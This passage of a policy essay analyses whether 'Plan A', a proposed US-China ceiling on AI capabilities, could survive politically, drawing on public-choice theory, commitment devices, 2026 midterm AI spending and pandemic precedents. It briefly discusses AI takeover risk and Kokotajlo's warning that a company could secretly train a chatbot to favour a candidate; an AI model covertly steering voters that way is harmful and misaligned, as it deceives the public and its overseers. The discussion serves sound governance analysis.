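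The AI Futures Project replies that the plan allows more trial and error. In a race, developers might have a few months to test ways of aligning their systems before handing control to them. Plan A would give them about ten more years, and outside researchers could see the results because companies would have to publish their methods. Regulators would ban only the most dangerous research practices and let several companies try their own approaches. As for GPT-2, the long pause would begin only once capabilities had reached roughly the highest level that people can control.

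The reply is persuasive on learning about AI systems. Trial and error requires survivors who can correct the error, and a misaligned superintelligence might leave no survivors. Krier doubts that AI will develop in such a sudden and uncontrollable way, and much of the dispute is about whether it will. His objection is stronger on learning about the rules. Once the United States and China have negotiated a ceiling, neither can freely test a different one, and every industry that has adapted to the old rule will resist a new one. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, does allow some flexibility, saying in the discussion that complete research transparency is not essential and that a weaker version would also work.

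Krier also warns that caps on computing power and robots create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning the extra income that goes to whoever holds a scarce permit. The plan favours cap-and-trade schemes, in which the government fixes a total and firms trade permits within it, as the most market-friendly way to regulate. Congress would still decide who receives the permits. In 2009 President Obama proposed that the government auction all the permits in a national carbon market. The bill that passed the House that June kept the cap, but its sponsors had won votes by agreeing to give away about 85 percent of the permits in the early years to electricity distributors, heavy industry and others. The bill then died in the Senate.

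### The state's own interests

Governments want AI for themselves, above all for defence and intelligence. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts.

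The courts have disagreed about the case. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

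The dispute concerned how the military uses a model, whereas Plan A limits how capable models may become. Still, a department that treats a supplier's two restrictions as a security risk is likely to seek an exemption from a general limit on capability. Defence ministries have won such exemptions before, and the European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems built solely for military purposes. The Pentagon would benefit from Plan A because the agreement would restrict China's military too, but a secret American exemption would give China a reason to leave.

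The AI Futures Project argues that its plan would add little to the US government's existing power. A president can already commandeer a company's production under the Defense Production Act or block its sales with export controls, and Plan A would at least let the public see what officials were doing. One reader objected that using those powers uses up a president's political capital and may fail in court. The Anthropic litigation supports both sides, since one court stopped the government and another let it proceed. A statute that expressly authorised a ceiling would make the government's actions easier to defend in court, whether it enforced the ceiling fairly or used it against a company it disliked.

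### What happened to environmental review

Tabarrok's example of regulation gone wrong is the National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, though they can still approve a project that does harm. The White House office that oversees NEPA found that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. The law has delayed wind farms and power lines as well as mines and motorways.

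NEPA did drift from its purpose, but it does not fit Stigler's theory well, because it mostly hurt the industries that build things. Opponents of projects gained the most, because a lawsuit could delay construction for years even if they eventually lost. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, found that agencies won about four-fifths of the NEPA appeals it counted for 2013 to 2022. NEPA's record supports Ball's warning about chokepoints, since anyone with a lawyer could use the law, whatever their grievance.

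Since 2023 all three branches of government have weakened it:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Congress set a two-year deadline for full impact statements and a normal limit of 150 pages |
| February 2025 | The White House moved to withdraw the government-wide NEPA regulations, leaving each agency to write its own procedures |
| May 2025 | The Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies and let agencies ignore the effects of separate projects, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* |
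| July 2025 | Congress let developers pay a fee for a faster review; an executive order sought quicker approvals for data centres |

Tabarrok was therefore right that a well-meant law can do damage for decades before anyone repairs it. The record also shows that politicians can repair such a law, and that a rule more than fifty years old could lose much of its force in about two years. A capability ceiling that proved too strict might likewise last far too long, and a sound one could weaken quickly once the industries it held back had allies in every branch of government. Delay itself is a weaker objection to Plan A than to NEPA, because Plan A is meant to postpone superintelligence, while NEPA was not designed to postpone solar farms.

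### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of November 2026 directly tested how much political power AI companies can buy. AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups beforehand, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker that puts the total at $79 million.

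| Network | Main backers | Aim | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Light federal rules that override state laws | Won mostly safe seats; lost all three competitive races that Gage counts |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
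| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI-industry money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Leading the Future's most expensive competitive race in the general election was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts this as the network's only competitive race, whereas Gage also counts House races in Montana and North Carolina. The most expensive race overall was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Stan notes that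 the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Win rates are a poor measure of this money's influence, because groups can raise them by backing favourites. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI donors copied, boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also calls for caution. Between them they claimed to have defeated eleven candidates, but both had opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total was ten. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, consider it unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results, though their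 employer, the Center for AI Safety, campaigns for regulation.

Groups that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million and Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million, although the benefits of safety are spread over everyone. These totals are weaker evidence against Olson's theory than they first appear, because scattered citizens did not pay most of the safety side's bill. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to Public First's parent organisation. This fits Yandle's theory, since Anthropic may fear AI and also expect to cope with strict rules better than its competitors, and its donations do not show which motive matters more. A safety plan that relies on one rich company's support could lose that support when the ceiling begins to cost the company money.

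Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after these results. That would help a bill pass, but business often has more influence over the details that follow. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that firms usually win when the public isn't watching and often lose when it is. A rule about how inspectors count chips would get much less public attention than a campaign. Leading the Future also ended the cycle with more than $20 million unspent and has said it will return in 2028.

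### How strong capture usually is

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) partly because they thought scholars diagnosed capture too easily. A rule that helps an industry may also help the public, and a regulator may fail through ignorance or lack of money. Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for evidence that policy shifted from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and worked for it. Many familiar accounts of capture do not meet that standard. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the early regulation of American radio, a textbook case of capture by large broadcasters, and found the evidence weak.

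Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where lobbying reduces the benefit but leaves some of it. They think the weak form is more common. If weak capture destroyed half of the 47-point improvement that Lifland's estimates imply for Plan A, the plan would still raise the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by more than 23 points. Capture would be strong if the leading firms got a ceiling set above anything they planned to build and the public relaxed because a ceiling existed.

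In the book's chapter on offshore drilling, Christopher Carrigan describes how a regulator can neglect safety even without industry lobbying. He argues that the Minerals Management Service did so before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 because it was also responsible for leasing the seabed and collecting royalties, and politicians of both parties wanted more oil and more revenue. Many people had instead blamed the spill on the oil companies' capture of the agency. An office that both set the capability ceiling and sold permits under it would face the same conflict, since a higher ceiling would bring in more money. After the spill, the government divided the agency's work among separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. Congress could likewise separate setting the ceiling from selling permits before the first sale.

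## How governments try to bind their successors

Public choice also supplies one of the best arguments for long-range plans. Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *The Reason of Rules*, take people as they are, "moral warts and all", and ask what rules would lead self-interested politicians to serve the public. They trace much political short-sightedness to the lack of such rules. Even a patient voter has reason to vote for short-term benefits, because she cannot control what later majorities will do with anything she saves.

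In their example, a voter chooses between two options. Option A is worth 1,000 to her if the next vote also goes her way, while option B gives her 600 in any case. If she were deciding only for herself, she would pick A because she could count on herself to follow through. As one voter among millions, she thinks the next vote has an even chance of going her way. If losing it would leave her with nothing, A is worth 500 on average, so she votes for B. A rule that raised her chance of winning the next vote above 60 percent would change her mind. In the same way, a voter might accept slower growth in 2030 if she were confident that nobody would throw away the gain in 2036.

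Someone must adopt a rule before it can bind later governments, and Brennan and Buchanan ask how reform could overcome the interests that oppose it. Their answer rests mostly on faith that citizens can improve the rules they live under.

### Why a good plan becomes tempting to break

A government may abandon a good plan even if it is neither selfish nor short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott (1977) proved this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* for a government that shares the public's goals and knows exactly what its policies will do. The committee that awarded them the economics Nobel Prize (2004) stressed that many policy decisions have this problem, called time inconsistency.

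One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government says it will not pay for dams and levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are there, the government will build levees rather than let them flood. So people build houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Each decision is sensible when the government makes it, yet the result is worse than if it had banned building on the plain from the start.

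The general argument needs only two periods. People act in the first period partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. A government that could fix its later policy at the start would choose the one for which

*a + bc = 0*

where *a* is the effect of a small change in the later policy on welfare, taking people's earlier decisions as given, *b* is the effect of expecting that change on those earlier decisions, and *c* is the effect of those decisions on welfare. When the second period arrives, the earlier decisions are in the past. The government then ignores *bc* and chooses the policy for which *a* = 0. The two choices match only if expectations had no effect on what people did, or if what they did had no effect on welfare.

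With a capability ceiling, the early decisions include whether China admits inspectors and whether firms build data centres for systems above the limit. Suppose that cooperation until 2040 is worth 10 to the United States and a race is worth 3. Suppose also that the United States gets 12 if China complies until 2035 and the US government then lifts the ceiling, because growth comes sooner and Chinese developers need time to respond. In 2035, the United States would therefore gain 2 by lifting the ceiling. But a Chinese government that foresees this in 2029 will refuse to comply, and a race will follow. The United States then gets 3 instead of 10 because it could not commit in 2029 to keeping the ceiling.

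A commitment device can therefore work by penalizing reversal, without making it impossible. In this example, the penalty to the later government has to be slightly more than 2, and it would have to rise as the systems at the ceiling improved.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone notices when a government breaks one, and suggest that changes to economic rules take effect only after two years. A two-year delay on raising the ceiling would always put a congressional election between the decision and its effect. Reductions could still take effect immediately. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues calculate that welfare is much lower when a central bank cannot commit to future policy than under inflation targeting.

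### Orders and statutes

Executive orders are the quickest way for a president to start a policy, but they are also the easiest policies for a successor to end. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that a president can generally revoke any earlier order. The service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces the history of a rule that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. George H. W. Bush introduced it, Bill Clinton revoked it within weeks of taking office, George W. Bush restored it and Barack Obama revoked it again.

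Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, notes that scholars of presidential power have mostly overlooked how easily successors can change executive orders. Even so, about three-quarters of the orders signed since 1937 have never been formally revoked. An order's effects last longer when it changes something physical. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered the recall of some armoured vehicles and other military equipment from local police forces. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the military had scrapped most of the equipment. A limit on AI training lacks this protection because officials must keep enforcing it.

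A president who wants to repeal a statute needs the support of both houses of Congress, usually including 60 of the 100 senators. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that only 27 bills became law in 2023. Because legislating is difficult, a ceiling is hard to enact and then hard to repeal. But Congress cannot use an ordinary law to require a larger majority for repeal, so a later Congress can always repeal the ceiling in the usual way.

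A statute can also become obsolete while still in force. SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its advanced reasoning system. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions.

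### Independent officials

Congress could let an independent agency set the ceiling, led by someone more cautious than the public. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a similar solution for central banks. A banker who dislikes inflation more than society does will resist the temptation to create it, but will also do too little for employment after a large economic shock. Rogoff found that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight.

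The same trade-off applies to AI. Suppose the right increase in the ceiling is zero in an ordinary year, but an official with the public's priorities gives in to pressure and raises it by 2. One year in ten, an emergency such as a pandemic makes 4 the right increase, and the same official raises it by 6. An official who gives accidents more weight than the public does makes proportionally smaller increases, so three times the weight makes each increase one-third as large. Error in the table is the average squared distance from the right increase.

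| Weight on accidents (public = 1) | Increase in an ordinary year (right answer 0) | Increase in an emergency (right answer 4) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

A weight of 3 is best here. An official who never raises the ceiling still does better than one who shares the public's priorities, unless emergencies occur in more than one year in four.

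Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, study a monetary authority with information that the public cannot check. They find that the best rule is a legal cap on inflation that lets the authority choose any rate below it. They would allow less freedom where the temptation to inflate is strong and the private information matters little. For AI, Congress could set an outer limit in law and let an agency set the working limit anywhere below it.

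McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the motive for breaking promises. A government that can write an agency's instructions can also rewrite them or replace the agency's leaders. In May 2025, for example, the Supreme Court let President Trump keep dismissed members of two independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

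Moving the temptation to someone else can still help, because a president who wants a higher ceiling must then fight openly with an official or with Congress, and the fight may hurt her more than the higher ceiling would help. McCallum also doubted that officials without a binding rule must give in, since nothing prevents a central bank from behaving well. But a central bank can build a reputation for keeping its word because it makes similar decisions year after year, whereas an AI regulator may face its greatest temptation only once.

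### Procedures that favour one side

Congress can also influence an agency's decisions by setting the procedures the agency must follow. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), explain why threatening to correct the agency later is not enough. Suppose the House wants a ceiling of 2, the Senate 3 and the president 5, and they settle on 3. If the agency lets the ceiling rise to 4, the president will prefer the new level and veto any reduction. If it rises to 6, all three will want it lower, but the president will veto anything below 4, because 4 is as close to 5 as 6 is. In either case, Congress cannot get back to 3 unless it can override a veto.

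McCubbins and colleagues therefore expect legislators to "stack the deck" in advance for the groups they want to help. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe before selling it, whereas in the 1980s regulators had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before they could stop its sale. Public notice and hearings slow an agency down and give supporters of the original bargain time to object. A ceiling law could likewise require a year's notice of an increase and proof from developers that it is safe, and it could pay independent researchers to check that proof.

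Such procedures may help the wrong people. The political scientist Steven Balla tested the theory in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), using a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays doctors. When the agency invited public comments, it responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. This was only one procedure in one programme, but AI developers would be in much the same position as the doctors facing cuts. They would find a rule about who must prove safety harder to exploit than an open invitation to comment.

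### Treaties, money and beneficiaries

A treaty makes a policy harder to reverse because a foreign government can retaliate. If China could restart its own training within weeks, an American president would gain much less by lifting the ceiling on training. US law protects a treaty less than the threat of retaliation does. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without Congress's approval, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Since December 2023, a statute has barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could attach a similar condition to an AI treaty, though a president might challenge it in court.

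Earmarked funding spares an agency from having to win its budget every year. Congress can easily stop an agency's work through a rider, a clause in a spending bill that forbids the agency to spend money on a particular activity. To avoid such yearly fights, Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from the Federal Reserve in 2010, but in July 2025 it cut the bureau's maximum funding by nearly half. Earmarking therefore removes the annual vote, but a determined majority can still cut the funding. A fee on chips already in use could fund AI inspectors without the conflict of interest that comes with selling permits.

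A policy can also create its own defenders, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. Retired Americans defend Social Security because they receive it every month. Under Plan A, the companies that caught up through published research would have a strong reason to defend the publication rule, because they would fall behind again if the leaders could keep secrets. They would have much less reason to defend the ceiling, since they too might earn more if it rose. The citizen's dividend raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

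### Agreeing on triggers in advance

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is might still agree on what would prove one side right. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that they agree on a list of triggers, such as an extreme pandemic, unemployment above 25 percent or an incident involving autonomous killer drones. If enough of these happened within a set period, both sides would become "much more open-minded" about slowing or pausing AI. Both sides could accept this because sceptics expect the triggers not to happen, while people worried about AI expect that they will.

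Suppose sceptics put the chance of the triggers happening at 5 percent and think they would lose 100 from a pause. Their expected loss from the agreement is then 5, which they might accept in return for a promise of no new restrictions in the meantime. If the worried side puts the chance at 60 percent, it may think it has the better deal. Once the triggers happen, though, the sceptics face the full loss of 100 and have a strong reason to dispute the evidence. They might say that AI did not cause the pandemic, or that the unemployment figure measures something else.

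Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the proposal in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He likes it in theory but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone should expect the parties to honour it. He says people have rushed past many warning signs they once considered obvious red lines. US budget history supports his doubt. In 1985 Congress set yearly deficit targets leading to a balanced budget in 1991, with automatic spending cuts if it missed them. It loosened the targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, and the 1991 deficit was $269 billion.

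A trigger in a statute would be stronger than Buterin's informal understanding. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs. If such a rule started a pause automatically, opponents could end the pause only by passing a new law, which supporters could try to block. That answers part of Mowshowitz's question, but the trigger might still come too late. Unemployment could reach 25 percent long after AI systems had become hard to control. Tests of dangerous capabilities could give an earlier warning, as long as the companies being restrained did not run them.

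### How much durability a device could buy

Friedman's 48 percent chance that Plan A's agreement fails within ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 6.3 percent a year, since 0.937¹⁰ is about 0.52. Halving the annual risk to about 3.2 percent would raise the chance that the agreement lasts ten years from 52 to about 72 percent.

| Risk of failure each year | Chance of lasting 4 years | 10 years | 20 years |
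|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 77% | 52% | 27% |
| 3.2% | 88% | 72% | 53% |
| 1.6% | 94% | 85% | 73% |

For a 90 percent chance of lasting ten years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 1 percent, a sixth of the original.

A single device is unlikely to achieve that, because it usually addresses only one source of failure. Suppose that 3 percentage points of the yearly risk come from new presidents, 2 from Congress underfunding the agency and 1.3 from China. A statute that cuts the risk from new presidents to 1 point raises ten-year survival to about 64 percent. Adding earmarked funding that halves the risk from Congress raises survival to about 71 percent.

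That calculation assumes that the devices fail independently. But a party with the presidency, the House and 60 senators could repeal the statute, abolish the agency and take its money in a single bill. Combining several domestic devices may therefore add little protection against a large, hostile majority, although it would still help against a hostile president who lacks one. The threat of Chinese retaliation is valuable partly because no American majority can repeal it.

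### Rules that outlive their reasons

Commitment devices protect bad rules as well as good ones. Winter and Bullock think governments have been terrible at predicting technology and that regulation is hard to change once adopted. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping and which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. A ceiling designed around today's training methods could also become obsolete, and commitment devices would make it harder to replace.

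Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to build the ability to regulate now and leave most binding decisions until they know more. They want companies to report on their most capable models, independent auditors to check safety policies, and employees to have legal protection when they report dangers. They also want governments to hire experts and test models themselves. They would spend almost unlimited public money on this while imposing very little on companies. They estimate that under one reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration, about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months.

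This programme suits politicians' incentives better than Plan A does, because few organised groups would lose much from it. It would also be useful under almost any later policy, including Plan A. Some critics fear that officials given more power to act would use it too readily or abuse it. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger of abuse, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

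Waiting can also make restrictions harder to impose, as in the flood plain example. While a government gathers information, companies build data centres, hire staff and promise investors returns from more capable systems. A later restriction destroys investments that an earlier one would have discouraged. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if the danger becomes imminent, but a government that waits until then will face richer opponents with more to lose. It could reduce this problem by announcing early that it will not compensate firms for hardware they cannot use, although investors might doubt that promise too.

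### Governments without competitive elections

A plan that began in 2029 would probably have to survive a change of leader in China too, even though China's leaders do not have to win competitive elections. In 2018 the national legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, so Xi Jinping can stay in office without a fixed end date. But he was born in 1953 and would be 87 by the end of 2040. Nobody can say when he will be replaced or what his successor will want.

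Time inconsistency does not depend on elections either, since the government in Kydland and Prescott's model faces none and still breaks its promises. A ruler whom no court or legislature can restrain has fewer ways to make a promise believable. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the English Crown could borrow far more after the revolution of 1688 because Parliament could now stop it from defaulting. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

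China limited most urban couples to one child from about 1980 until 2015, long after the birth rate had fallen below the level needed to replace the population. It kept strict Covid controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022. Both policies lasted as long as the leadership wanted them. Such persistence would help an AI agreement while Chinese leaders believed in it, but would offer little protection if they changed their minds.

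The political scientist Kurt Gaubatz found in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations* (1996) that military alliances between liberal democracies lasted longer than those between other states or between a democracy and a non-democracy. An AI agreement between the United States and China would also join a democracy and a non-democracy, though unlike in an alliance, each side could inspect the other's computers. Its terms would also affect how long it lasted, because a Chinese government that signed an unequal deal under pressure would have a reason to leave once it grew stronger. Mowshowitz reports that one commentator, Yishan, thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not a deal that locked in American superiority. Mowshowitz doubts that an American government would offer equality without getting a lot in return.

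American law can reduce only the American share of the risk. If half of the 6.3 percent yearly risk comes from Beijing, halving the American half raises the chance of lasting ten years from 52 to about 61 percent. If the United States were certain to keep its word, the chance would still be only about 72 percent.

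## The argument that a crisis would create the political will

Supporters of Plan A mostly agree that today's Congress and president would reject it. They want it written anyway, because they expect alarming events in AI to change what voters and politicians will accept. But they have to explain both why a government would adopt the plan and why later governments would keep to it after the alarm faded.

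### From alarm to adoption

The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982, in a new preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, that only a crisis produces real change and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says the AI Futures Project published its plan with this in mind. He asks opponents what they expect the government to do once the crisis is obvious, and whether they would prefer that to the plan.

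The crisis begins with several "Mythos moments", which Alexander names after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed the US government in 2026. Officials conclude that they have lost control of events, while analysts warn that if the US slowed down alone, it would help China. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that the candidates can promise one of five policies: race at full speed (Plan D), slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China (Plan C), do the same while holding China back through export controls or sabotage (Plan B), make the deal (Plan A), or shut everything down (Plan S). The winner carries out the policy they campaigned on.

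A crisis makes voters want action, but not necessarily Plan A. Alexander predicted in an April 2025 post, which he reprints beside his case for Plan A, that AI would first frighten people through hacking. He thought this would hurt supporters of a pause, because nobody would want China's automated hackers to get ahead. A bad cyberattack in 2028 could therefore win votes for Plan B.

The last step of the argument concerns the 2030s, when the deal already exists. Alexander writes that the plan relies on AI forecasters with good track records, which voters, politicians and journalists consult about the long-term effects of policies. This would reduce rational ignorance, since a voter could ask a trusted system instead of spending an evening reading a 90-page plan. But she would still gain almost nothing from checking whether the system deserved her trust, and companies that wanted a higher ceiling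 would offer their own forecasters. Kokotajlo himself warned, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), that a company could secretly train a chatbot to favour its preferred candidate. His remedy is to make companies publish how they train their models.

In the same interview, he said voters in the scenario demand that politicians take lie-detector tests about what they plan to do in office. The tests would catch a candidate who already meant to lift the ceiling, but they would miss cases of time inconsistency, such as a candidate who sincerely promises in 2036 to keep the ceiling and changes her mind in 2038.

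### What the scenario assumes

*AI 2040* predicts only what would follow if governments adopted Plan A, not what the US government will do. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Alexander says that in the scenario America makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them.

Assuming a wise government is reasonable for finding flaws in a plan, because a plan that fails even under a wise government is a bad one. But the assumption provides no evidence that a real government would act. Dave Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. His objection also applies to persistence, since an America that makes only good choices will keep the ceiling in 2036 whatever its voters want. The authors do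 not think real governments would be so reliable, as their 48 percent estimate for collapse or serious impairment shows.

A commenter on *AI 2040* thinks its plan would fail because it lets researchers publish more efficient ways to train AI, but still wants a plan ready in case political will appears suddenly. The commenter considers a sudden shift like this one of the likelier ways to get lucky. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that the field already has enough ideas but lacks the will to use them. Milton Friedman's advice does not address that lack, because he assumed that the crisis would supply the will.

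### The emergency of 2020

On 27 March 2020 Donald Trump signed a law adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits, after the Senate passed it 96 to 0. Few people would have predicted this in January. Mowshowitz quotes Dave Kasten, who expects events to make most early reactions to Plan A outdated, just as they would have made a January opinion about those benefits outdated. Mowshowitz adds the examples of lockdowns, trillions of dollars in payments and vaccine mandates, all in response to a disease with, by his estimate, a low single-digit percentage chance of death. He also thinks more planning in January and February would have been extremely valuable, though most people dismissed the danger then.

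The pandemic is good evidence that governments can adopt measures within weeks that had looked impossible, but much weaker evidence that they can sustain them.

| US measure | Began | Ended | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statewide stay-at-home orders | March–April 2020 | Mostly May–June 2020 | 1 to 3 months |
| Extra $600 a week for the unemployed | March 2020 | July 2020 | 4 months |
| Monthly child tax credit payments | July 2021 | December 2021 | 6 months |
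| Federal health agency's ban on many evictions | September 2020 | August 2021 | Almost a year |
| Expulsion of migrants under a public health law | March 2020 | May 2023 | About 3 years |
| Pause in federal student loan payments | March 2020 | October 2023 | 3½ years |

The stay-at-home orders restricted people most and ended first. The loan pause, which saved tens of millions of borrowers money every month, lasted longest and continued through a change of governing party. The end of these measures was not a failure, however, because politicians intended most of them to be temporary and vaccines removed much of the reason for them.

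Preparation for the next pandemic is a closer parallel to Plan A. In September 2021, when Covid was still killing well over a thousand Americans a day, the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on it over seven to ten years. Congress had agreed on Covid relief within weeks, but even during the pandemic it would not pay for a decade of prevention, and it never funded most of the programme.

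Kokotajlo's favourite precedent is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which seemed impossible until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. He imagines American and Chinese officials working together on AI as the two wartime staffs did, in constant contact and without much trust. But that alliance depended on a visible enemy, and the allies were rivals again within two years of victory. An AI agreement that worked would prevent the danger from appearing, so the parties would lack a visible enemy from the start.

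### What emergencies leave behind

The economist Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) is a history of how the US government grew through the Depression and two world wars. Higgs found a ratchet effect, in which government expands in a crisis and only partly shrinks afterwards, because people grow used to its new role and the beneficiaries defend it. Officials then put the surviving powers to other uses. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, relied on a 1917 law about trading with wartime enemies when he closed the banks in 1933.

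The ratchet preserves some crisis measures better than others, so it may help Plan A less than it seems to. The number of Americans who owed federal income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, and employers still deduct the tax from wages under a system Congress introduced in 1943. Wartime price controls were mostly gone by the end of 1946, after meat producers had held back cattle in protest. Later governments could spend the tax revenue on anything, whereas price controls gave officials little to spend and producers a reason to fight. The power to inspect data centres resembles the tax because officials could find new uses for it, but a capability ceiling is more like the price controls.

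The migrant expulsions followed Higgs's pattern. The government expelled people more than 2.5 million times under a law intended to stop disease, and several states went to court to keep the policy mainly because it limited immigration.

The blogger 1a3orn fears something similar in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026). Plan A would put nearly all AI computing where governments can physically monitor it. Rules against keeping customers' data would provide some privacy, but the strongest version of these rules would cover only the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide, while the plan would allow up to 100 billion without that protection. 1a3orn expects governments to drop the privacy rules because the rest of the plan works without them. One of the plan's authors replied that the other plans, except a complete shutdown, would make surveillance worse, and that Plan A would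 still work with much more private computing. Even if a more private version would work, that alone gives governments no reason to choose it.

Some emergencies do produce lasting rules that serve their purpose. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was struggling when the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In October 1962 Congress passed a law, still in force, requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The episode fits Milton Friedman's account well, since a bill was ready when the scandal broke. But Congress dropped the parts meant to lower drug prices, Kefauver's main aim. The rule also lets a company sell its drug once it has the proof, while a ceiling would hold companies back for years whatever they proved.

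Milton Friedman published a case for floating exchange rates in 1953. The major currencies floated twenty years later, when the system of fixed rates collapsed, and they still float. But a government can float its currency by no longer defending a fixed rate, whereas it would have to enforce a ceiling on AI capabilities every year.

### Disagreement that information would not settle

Dave Friedman calls the argument an "awakening" theory of politics. Its premise is that people who reject Plan A have not understood the danger and will change their minds when they do. He thinks Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under an agreement that exposed their research and limited their armed forces. China would also want access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make.

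Kokotajlo agrees with part of this. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously and think time is on their side, and that they will not want a deal as long as they hold both views. In his better reply, he appeals to interests that do not depend on fear of AI. A president and a chief executive could each lose a struggle for control of superintelligence, and other countries' fear of American dominance could start a war. This is less persuasive to anyone who expects to win. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

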